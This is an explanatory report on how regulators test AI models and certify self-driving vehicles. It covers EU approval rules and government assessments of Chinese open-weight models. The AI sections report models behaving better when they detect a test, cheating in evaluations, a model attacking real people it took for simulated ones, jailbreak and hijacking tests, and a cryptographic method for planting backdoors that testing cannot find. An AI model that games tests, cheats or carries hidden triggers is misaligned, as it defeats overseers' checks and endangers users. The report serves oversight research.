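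Developers can also identify patterns in a model's internal activity that accompany suspicion of a test, suppress them, and repeat the test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) explains that when Anthropic suppressed patterns associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. A forum post by Ivanov quotes a similar experiment on another Anthropic model, in which suppressing one such pattern led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior". Random interventions had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. At least part of these models' good behaviour in tests therefore depended on recognising that they were being tested.

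It is unclear how large that part is for the newest models. In its own audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But Cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company published little or nothing about whether test awareness made those choices better or worse.

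Systems can also behave worse when tested. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for those that most often stated a mistaken view of the test's purpose. In a more serious case in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside a UK AISI cybersecurity test by tampering with software they might install. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reconstructed the incident in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems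 right, since a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones in a test may do so in use.

### Cheating

A model can also distort a test by breaking its rules, even if it behaves the same way elsewhere. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) covers tests in which a model must hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. Cheating meant any action that was outside the task or prohibited by the rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer that ran the test. A second AI model read the full record of each run and flagged violations. The researchers had checked this monitor against examples they identified by hand, but it could still miss cases, so its counts are minimum estimates.

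Every model tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475 runs) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to the news site The Decoder. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. When asked about their actions afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

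Recognising a test can make cheating easier. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

If cheating inflates a hacking score, a regulator will think the model is more dangerous than it is, which is a fairly safe error. But cheating in a test of whether a model can find faults in medical software would make an incompetent product look competent. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and knows of no successful cheating in those results. Manual review takes time, and examiners need to see the model's intermediate steps as well as its final answer.

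### Triggers that no test will find

A malicious developer could hide a fault much better than Volkswagen did. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can add a secret trigger to a model that no efficient black-box test will find. Volkswagen's cars exceeded emissions limits whenever they were on the road, so measuring them there was enough to reveal the fault. A model with such a trigger behaves normally even in use, until someone with the secret activates it.

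The construction uses digital signatures, the technique by which a computer checks that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Let *f* be an honest model that decides loan applications. The developer delivers a different model, *g*:

g(x) = f(x), unless *x* contains a valid signature
g(x) = whatever the developer chooses, if it does

Anyone with the key can turn a refused application into an approved one by making small changes that encode a signature. Without the key, finding even one application on which *f* and *g* differ is as hard as forging a signature. At a common level of security, a random guess would succeed about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. The statistical bound from a clean test still holds for applications that arrive at random, but it does not cover applications that someone with the key has altered.

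An inspector with white-box access has a better chance of detecting this construction, because the signature check has to be somewhere in the model. The same paper contains a stronger result for certain simple training methods that begin by drawing random numbers. A dishonest developer can choose those numbers to plant a trigger, and even an inspector with all the parameters and training data cannot efficiently distinguish the model from one trained honestly.

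White-box review therefore cannot guarantee that a model has no trigger. But the second proof does not cover the way developers train large language models, and neither result implies that real models contain such triggers or that inspectors would miss one that was less well hidden, so it would be a mistake to abandon white-box review because of these results. The second construction works only if the developer controls the random numbers. A regulator could prevent it by supplying those numbers and verifying that the developer used them, but this would require access to the training process.

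### Making tests harder to recognise

An unannounced test needs the least cooperation from the developer. A regulator can buy a car from a dealer, book a robotaxi or open an ordinary account with an AI company, but the supplier may still recognise the customer as a regulator. The New York Times revealed in 2017 that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify suspected city officials and show them a fake version of its app.

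A test can also reveal to an AI model who is running it. In April 2026, UK AISI described an experiment with the AI agent OpenClaw in a sealed environment. The agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of the human operators, despite the institute's initial countermeasures.

Realistic tests work better. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took real conversations with an older model, removed the older model's last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They then asked GPT-5.2 whether each conversation came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, 5.1 per cent of the simulated ones and almost 100 per cent of those from traditional tests. If the model acted on these labels, the correction factor in the formula above would be almost exactly 1 for the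 simulation and very large for the traditional tests.

The simulation also predicted how often each kind of bad behaviour would occur after release, and its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. It cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it would miss a secret trigger, because ordinary conversations do not contain it.

The real conversations belong to the developer, but Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that users contributed in 2023 and 2024. For three recent OpenAI models, the predictions were within a factor of about three of the true rates on average. The average error was only slightly worse when the grader couldn't see the models' reasoning, as would usually be the case for an outside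 examiner. Errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of failure most closely tied to agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks.

A regulator could run such a test on any model that is open to the public, without asking its developer. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models by four developers this way. But they had private records only from OpenAI, so they could check their predicted failure rates only for its models. A regulator dealing with an uncooperative foreign company could estimate a failure rate but couldn't check how accurate the estimate was.

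Comparing test results with field data is the most direct check, and it exposed Volkswagen because anyone could measure a car's exhaust on a public road. Conversations with an AI model are private, so outsiders have to rely on complaints, published transcripts and any reports the law requires. The evidence also arrives late. Volkswagen had been selling the American cars for more than five years before the university's results appeared.

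The developer of an open-weight model may have no usage records to share. But a regulator with enough expertise can suppress the model's internal signs of test awareness, as Anthropic did with its own models, and check whether the model then behaves worse.

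## Government tests of foreign AI models

A government can test an open-weight model without asking the developer, because it can download a complete copy. The US government does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre had a new name by December 2026, as the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. Since September 2025 it has published assessments of models from three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. These assessments do not approve or forbid anything, but they are a good record of how much an examiner can learn about a foreign model without its developer's help.

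### Testing without the developer

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) sets out the procedure for a model that Z.ai released on 16 June 2026:

1. CAISI downloaded the trained parameters from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It sent nothing to Z.ai's API, the online service through which customers use Z.ai's own copy.
2. It used the settings that Z.ai recommends. It also chose a compressed version of the model, which stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users.
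3. It repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, one of graduate-level science questions and one of competition mathematics. Matching those scores made it unlikely that CAISI had set the model up wrongly.
4. It ran benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, in software engineering, hacking, science and mathematics. Some are public and some are private.
5. It tested the model's safeguards with harmful requests, both plainly worded and wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.
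6. It tested resistance to hijacking by planting malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents that the model was handling for a simulated user.

CAISI then combines the capability results into one score, using a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It assumes that each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and that the chance of success is

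pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, then rescales them so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026), that model scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

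CAISI also uses the score to estimate how many months a model is behind the frontier. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind because the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. A single score doesn't show how much the gap varies between benchmarks. DeepSeek's model scored within three points of GPT-5.5 on one mathematics benchmark but 34 points below it on a private software benchmark.

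### Five assessments in a year

| Model | Assessment published | Main capability finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | About 8 months behind the US frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released 6 months earlier |
| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | Better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, well below the leading models |
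| GLM-5.3 | 17 September 2026 | The most capable open-weight model at hacking |

The safeguard results changed more than the capability results. In the first assessment, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow a hijacker's instructions. With a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models. Less than a year later, none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI searched automatically for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist them for longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed US models.

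GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious hacking requests, each of which stated a harmful purpose. But it never refused during ten long tasks that involved building a working exploit, which is code that turns a software flaw into an attack. Those tasks did not state a harmful purpose, and an attacker could avoid stating one too. A regulator who saw only the 30 requests would have thought the safeguards much stronger than they are.

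Kimi K3 was a special case because, when UK AISI and CAISI tested it, Moonshot AI had opened the model to users (on 16 July 2026) but had not yet released its parameters. The way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of tests, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 reached it on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

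Kimi K3 succeeded at none of the 41 tasks, but by the 3/*n* rule its true success rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, if the tasks are a fair sample of the flaws an attacker would try. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten different flaws would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The sample may not be fair, since every task concerns the same component and the model receives the patch that fixes the flaw. The result is strong evidence that Kimi K3 was behind the leading models, which succeeded about 49 per cent of the time, but weak evidence that it could not succeed at all.

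The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once given initial access.

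These findings were soon out of date, as Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, three weeks after the Kimi K3 assessment. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better in Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench. In a later Japanese government test, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the same 41 tasks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions.

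### What private benchmarks add

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, and often the answers. This material may end up in a model's training data by accident, or a developer may tune the model to do well on that kind of question. A private benchmark avoids the accidental exposure and makes the tuning much harder. In PortBench, CAISI's private benchmark for software engineering, a model must rewrite a working program in another programming language and pass hidden checks. In SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark, models must fix real faults reported in popular software projects.

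| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 |

GLM-5.2 is 12 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on the public benchmark and 19 points behind on the private one. The public gap is smaller because scores near the top of a scale have less room to differ. Measured in odds, as in CAISI's own model, Opus 4.8 leads by a factor of about 2.2 on both. The comparison with the older Opus 4.6 is better evidence that the public score may overstate GLM-5.2's ability. GLM-5.2 is almost level with Opus 4.6 on the public benchmark, where the odds differ by a factor of 1.2, but well behind on the private one, where they differ by a factor of 2.1.

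This does not prove that Z.ai trained its model on the answers, because rewriting a whole program is a different skill from repairing a fault, and GLM-5.2 may simply be worse at it. Either way, a buyer who relied on the public score would expect too much of the model. Public scores can also mislead buyers about American models. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on the public benchmark but loses to it badly on the private one.

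Developers also choose which public results to publish. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with models about two months old, while CAISI's tests put it level with models eight months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Moonshot AI is also suspected of tuning a model to benchmarks. Clark wrote in *Import AI 465* that some weaknesses in Kimi K3 smelled like "benchmaxxing", though he is a co-founder of Anthropic, a competitor.

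Outsiders cannot check a private benchmark. Z.ai cannot point to a badly written PortBench question, and a regulator in another country has to trust CAISI's description. CAISI can at least keep the questions from the developer by running the model on its own servers. It tests closed American models through cloud services, however, and depends on the providers not to keep the questions.

### How hard the examiner tried

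A test score depends on both the model and the examiner. A model may fail because it lacks an ability or because the examiner gave it a poor prompt, too little time or faulty tools. Examiners try to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. If they do it badly, a foreign developer who does not cooperate will not correct them.

Japan's AI Safety Institute initially underestimated a Chinese model's ability to write exploits because of how its test software was set up. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 first averaged 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, far below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. According to the logs, in 32 of the 41 tasks the model never called the tool that runs and scores an exploit. The institute changed three settings in the software that passes information to the model, so that it used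 its reasoning mode and kept its earlier reasoning between steps. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34, nearly 14 times as much, and GLM-5.2 rose to 3.37. Because the institute changed all three settings at once, it cannot tell which mattered most.

CAISI's check against published scores might not have caught this mistake. The two scores it reproduced for GLM-5.2 came from short-answer questions, but the Japanese error concerned long tasks with tools. A better check would also reproduce a published score on such a task. Z.ai had published one for GLM-5.3, reporting 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, as Baptista and Chen of Reuters noted. That is about 8.7 points out of 16, close to the corrected Japanese result.

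Even competent examiners get different scores for the same model. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute normally allowed one. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), describes a third method, in which Z.ai ran the model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, and credited each task with every ability the model had shown in any of three versions. A regulator comparing the three scores would be comparing the test methods as much as the model.

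It is unclear how much of a model's capability a test still misses after the examiner has fixed the obvious errors. The British institute AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026) that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It added that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" open-weight models because it had not tuned the tests to them. Iozzo found in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus on harder software, but that a good harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, closed most of the gap.

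Iozzo's result concerns finding flaws, while the British tests cover a wider range of hacking skills, so both can be right. For a regulator worried about misuse, though, the higher estimate is safer to plan around, because attackers choose their own tools and can afford to keep trying. A full run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI gave each model the same amount of computation per attempt, but an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for every one with Opus.

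A model's refusals can also hide its capabilities. Anyone with the parameters can edit them so that the model stops refusing, a procedure known as abliteration, but CAISI did not test models altered this way. This omission probably had little effect on its hacking results, since GLM-5.2 did not refuse the exploit tasks. It matters more for the biology results, because the model declined some sensitive questions. CAISI therefore calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

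### What stays out of sight

CAISI did not have access to the training data or the Chinese developers' own tests in any of these evaluations. It can establish that GLM-5.2 answers a dangerous biology question, but not whether Z.ai knew this before release or which dangerous material the company tried to remove from the training data. The published assessment of GLM-5.2 also does not include a search for hidden triggers, although CAISI's mandate includes looking for backdoors in foreign systems.

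CAISI did not test Z.ai's own API, the service that most people use, so the results may not apply to a hospital that subscribes to it. CAISI warned that tests through the API could come out differently, especially on security and safeguards. When Z.ai serves the model through the API, it can add filters, log conversations or switch to a newer version without notice.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as Z.ai released it, but other companies can retrain it. A firm that turns it into a legal assistant may weaken the model's resistance to hijacking without noticing, and nobody has to submit the retrained model for another test.

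### A measurement with a national purpose

American officials have presented the results in terms of national competition. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek assessment, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The centre's mandate includes assessing international competition and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A British or Brazilian regulator therefore has some reason to wonder whether CAISI would publish an unfavourable finding about an American model as readily as one about a Chinese model.

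Any bias is more likely to be in the choice of what to measure than in the scores. The DeepSeek assessment counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives but reported no matching count for any other government. It also measured how many months models were behind the American frontier, which shows who is ahead in AI development. A regulator deciding whether hospitals may use a model needs to know how often it makes dangerous mistakes, and a model that is eight months behind could be adequate.

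The scores are fairly reliable. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models, though neither finding helps the case for American dominance. The Japanese institute, which has no American industry to promote, also ranked GLM-5.3 above GLM-5.2. The British institute's figure of 4 to 7 months is close to CAISI's for GLM-5.2. Tests by commercial rivals call for more caution. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published for Anthropic, which sells Claude, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests and never got past those of protected Claude models.

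### What a cooperating developer adds

American developers let CAISI test versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the outer layer of safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because a blocked request would look like a lack of ability. CAISI switched the filters back on to test the safeguards. An outside examiner with an ordinary account could test the models only with the filters on, and would probably underestimate what they could do if someone bypassed the filters.

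Developers that cooperate also give examiners time. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, when Anthropic could still have changed it. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 appeared a month after anyone could download the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Because the release of Kimi K3's parameters was delayed, the two governments had their findings a few days before the planned date, but they had no power to postpone it. Early access to American models depends on voluntary agreements, so a developer could withdraw it.

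Internal documents can change an outside judgement in ways that testing cannot. In October 2026 METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims it did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

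METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. No test of the finished models would have revealed this, because the monitoring is separate from them. Even with this access, METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Because Anthropic chose to take part, the review is also weak evidence of what a reluctant developer's files would contain.

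### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that examiners need more than a model's replies. An examiner with only black-box access has to guess which inputs might cause a failure. Access to the parameters makes the search far more efficient, because the examiner can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output. The examiner can also retrain the model briefly to see whether an ability it seems to lack is easy to restore, or study its internal activity for signs of what produced an answer. Casper, Ezell and colleagues also called for "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the results of internal tests, most of which is process evidence in the terms used here.

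Developers' main objection is again the risk of leaks. Besides inspection at a secure site, Casper and colleagues propose remote access that lets auditors run such analyses without letting them copy the model, under contracts with penalties for disclosure. All of this requires the developer's consent. The objection doesn't apply to open-weight models, because their parameters are already public.

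CAISI had every parameter of GLM-5.2, but the tests it published mostly consisted of giving the model inputs and judging its outputs. It reported no retraining to recover hidden abilities and no study of the model's internal activity. Methods for interpreting internal activity are still unreliable, but retraining is better understood, and it would answer a question CAISI left open: what GLM-5.2 can do in biology once someone removes its refusals.

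How much access an examiner needs also depends on what the examiner wants to show. Black-box access was enough to prove that GLM-5.3 can build working exploits, because the Japanese institute ran the code and it worked. Black-box access provides much weaker evidence that a model cannot do something. The institute's first run seemed to show such an inability, until the institute checked its records and found that the model had submitted nothing for scoring in most of the tasks.

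## Auditing the manufacturer of a self-driving vehicle

CAISI could not make Z.ai hand over its internal tests, because Z.ai did not need CAISI's permission for anything. A company must get permission to sell driverless vehicles in the European Union, so the authority that grants it can demand documents and question the engineers who wrote them. The rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current version dates from 24 March 2026. They apply to vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and to cars that park themselves. They would cover a robotaxi such as Baidu's if the company brought it to an EU country.

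### From application to certificate

The manufacturer applies to a national authority, such as RDW in the Netherlands. The application describes the operational design domain, sensors and main functions, outlines the software, and summarises the manufacturer's own tests and how uncertain their results are. The manufacturer must declare that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks, meaning that it exposes passengers and other road users to no more risk than a human-driven vehicle would in comparable service.

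The manufacturer chooses the numerical target for that comparison. The regulation suggests one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), but accepts other measures if the manufacturer can justify them. By the 3/*n* rule, proving the suggested rate by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night. Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to only about 11 million hours at 25 miles per hour. Applicants therefore need other evidence that they meet the target, and most of the procedure examines that evidence.

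The authority cannot approve a vehicle unless the manufacturer has a valid certificate for its safety management system. Auditors check that the company has working procedures for designing and testing the driving system, tracking faults, releasing new versions and collecting data from vehicles in use. They also check that the departments responsible for safety and cybersecurity communicate, and that the company regularly commissions independent internal audits, for example every two years.

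The auditors must be competent in two technical standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a sensor that stops working. ISO/PAS 21448 covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun. The certificate lasts up to three years. The authority can repeat its checks at any time, and must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings that the company does not address immediately.

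*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) widened this audit from the manufacturer's suppliers to any organisation involved in developing, making or deploying the system. When a European carmaker buys its driving software from a Chinese or American company, the carmaker is the applicant, but it must ensure, through contracts or other arrangements, that the foreign developer meets most of the same safety management requirements.

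The authority then assesses the safety concept, the regulation's name for a description of the measures that keep the vehicle safe. Together with the analysis behind it, this description serves as a safety case. One accepted method, fault tree analysis, starts from an accident and works back to its possible causes. If the accident is a collision with a pedestrian, the causes might include a blinded camera, software that misclassified the pedestrian as a signpost, and a brake command that never arrived. For each cause, the manufacturer describes a countermeasure, such as a second type of sensor, and a test that shows it works. In another method, failure mode and effects analysis, the manufacturer assumes that each component in turn has failed and traces the consequences.

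Assessors spot-check the manufacturer's safety argument rather than reviewing all of it. They check whether the argument is logical, whether the manufacturer's tests cover a reasonable range of situations, and whether the engineers built what the documents describe.

The authority must also conduct or witness tests on a track and on the road. Testers feed false signals into individual components to see how the car handles a failure. The minimum list of driving tests includes roundabouts, roadworks, a police officer directing traffic, and a pedestrian crossing near a ball or a shopping bag. The authority skips tests that fall outside the operational design domain, can add others, and chooses the speeds and positions. The manufacturer can use simulation for other evidence, but not in place of these tests. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives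 authorities guidance on conducting them.

Some tests have an exact pass mark. When another vehicle moves into the car's lane, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here *v* is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle, β is its braking deceleration, ρ is the delay before it starts to brake and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For an ordinary car, the regulation sets β at 6 metres per second squared, ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres per hour, the formula gives 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. If the other vehicle cuts in with less time than that before impact, a collision does not count as a failure. For a shuttle with standing passengers, who would fall if it braked hard, the threshold is 3.63 seconds. An authority can check this requirement without knowing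 anything about the software.

If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that records the operational design domain, the top speed, the sensors and the software version. It also lists the countries and areas for which the manufacturer has declared that the system was assessed against local traffic rules. Approval means the authority considers the remaining risk acceptable for sale. The manufacturer stays responsible for the system's safety throughout its life.

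### Three sets of documents

The regulation divides the manufacturer's documents into three parts.

| Part | What it contains | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Information document | Brief entries on the operational design domain, functions, components, safety concept and test results | The authority, as part of the approval |
| Formal documentation package | Fuller descriptions of how the system works, its inputs and outputs, its limits and its responses to failure | The authority, for at least ten years after production ends |
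| Confidential analysis | Hazard and failure analyses, and the detailed plans and results of the manufacturer's tests | The manufacturer, for ten years after production ends |

The manufacturer does not have to hand over the third part, but it must let the authority inspect it, for example at the manufacturer's engineering site, both during the approval and afterwards. This protects trade secrets while letting an assessor read the analysis, which contains most of the reasons for believing that the car is safe. The documents the authority keeps mainly describe how the car is supposed to work.

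Inspectors who leave the site without a copy of the confidential analysis cannot go back to a calculation when a new question occurs to them, or compare it with another manufacturer's. Officials in another country who want to check the decision can request the documents in the approval file, but these do not include the analysis.

The rule largely makes up for the authority's limited legal power over a foreign developer, because a company that keeps the assessors out gets no approval. Chinese data law and a shortage of expert staff can still limit what the authority learns.

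In a thorough inspection, assessors could see which hazards the developer's engineers considered, which scenarios they tested and how well the car performed. They could ask why the engineers thought the results were good enough, and check whether the company tracks faults and corrects them before releasing a new version.

The regulation does not require the manufacturer to show anyone its source code, trained parameters or training data. The manufacturer must outline the software architecture, identify its design methods and tools, and show how it developed the driving logic. If the system keeps learning in use, the manufacturer must also document how it processes the data. A developer could probably meet these requirements with a good description of its training procedure, but the assessors might not learn that the training recordings contained no flooded roads.

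The regulation sets stricter requirements for the data used to check a simulator than for the data used to train the driving system. A manufacturer that relies on simulated tests must document those data, show that they cover the simulated functions, and explain how their quality affects the results.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed narrowing this gap with an "AI management system". Companies would follow set procedures for managing data, developing models and changing them, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. This would bring training data into the audit, although auditors would examine how the company handles the data more than the data themselves. The proposal is also meant to spare authorities from having to approve each updated model again. Another working document on AI in vehicles, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats every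 retrained system as a new version that needs fresh assessment. The second approach is safer as long as nobody can predict from the training procedure how retraining will change the car's driving.

### What the authority's sample can find

The manufacturer plays a large part in deciding how its own vehicle is assessed. The regulation lists some scenarios, but the manufacturer must derive the rest for its operational design domain from expert judgement or recorded traffic. It must explain its method and cover normal driving, dangerous situations and failures. It can also depart from the regulation's parameters if it documents its reasons and shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk.

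The rules for self-parking cars show how much can depend on these choices. The authority sets the pass mark and tests whether the car stops for the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight places, such as behind a bend or at the foot of a ramp. But the manufacturer specifies this object, defined as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. If the manufacturer chose something larger than a crawling child, the car could pass all eight tests and still be unsafe in a family car park. The authority would have to notice this and insist on a smaller object.

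The value of spot checks also depends on how common the errors are. If a fraction *d* of the claims in a safety file are wrong and an assessor checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong claim is

1 − (1 − d)ᵏ

Suppose an assessor checks 20 of the 500 claims in a file and always recognises a wrong one. If 5 per cent of the claims are wrong, the assessor has about a 64 per cent chance of finding an error. If only one claim is wrong, the chance is 4 per cent. Spot checks are therefore much better at exposing a careless manufacturer than at finding one serious mistake in a careful manufacturer's file.

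Assessors can improve these odds by concentrating on the claims that matter most, and the regulation calls for targeted checks. But if the engineers never thought of a situation, the file contains no claim, analysis or test result about it for assessors to sample. An assessor has to think of the situation independently, perhaps because another company's car has already had trouble with it.

Simulation needs its own checks, because a manufacturer can produce any number of good results with a simulator that is too forgiving. The manufacturer must write a "simulation handbook" for the authority that states the simulator's assumptions and limits, compares its output with physical tests, identifies which inputs affect the results most, and estimates the remaining uncertainty. The authority assesses this evidence and may run its own physical tests to check it.

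Until recently, each company had to devise its own way to present such evidence. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the International Organization for Standardization published a common method in November 2026. This should help an authority compare a foreign developer's simulator with a domestic one, but the authority still depends on the manufacturer for most comparisons between simulation and real driving.

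### Two UN instruments

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted what The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles. Countries cooperate on vehicle rules under two treaties, so the forum adopted two instruments, whose technical requirements are largely the same.

UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty under which countries recognise each other's approvals. The regulation is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027. It will not apply in countries that have objected or given notice that they do not intend to apply it yet.

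The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 treaty that the United States has joined. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member should start the process of adopting all or part of it into national law, or explain in writing why it cannot. Manufacturers have to follow the regulation only where a country has adopted it into law.

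Regulation No. 185 and the Global Technical Regulation both require a safety case, an audited safety management system and evidence from simulation, track tests and road tests. Under Regulation No. 185, an approval authority examines all of this before the vehicle is sold. The Global Technical Regulation also has to work in countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so who does the checking depends on national law.

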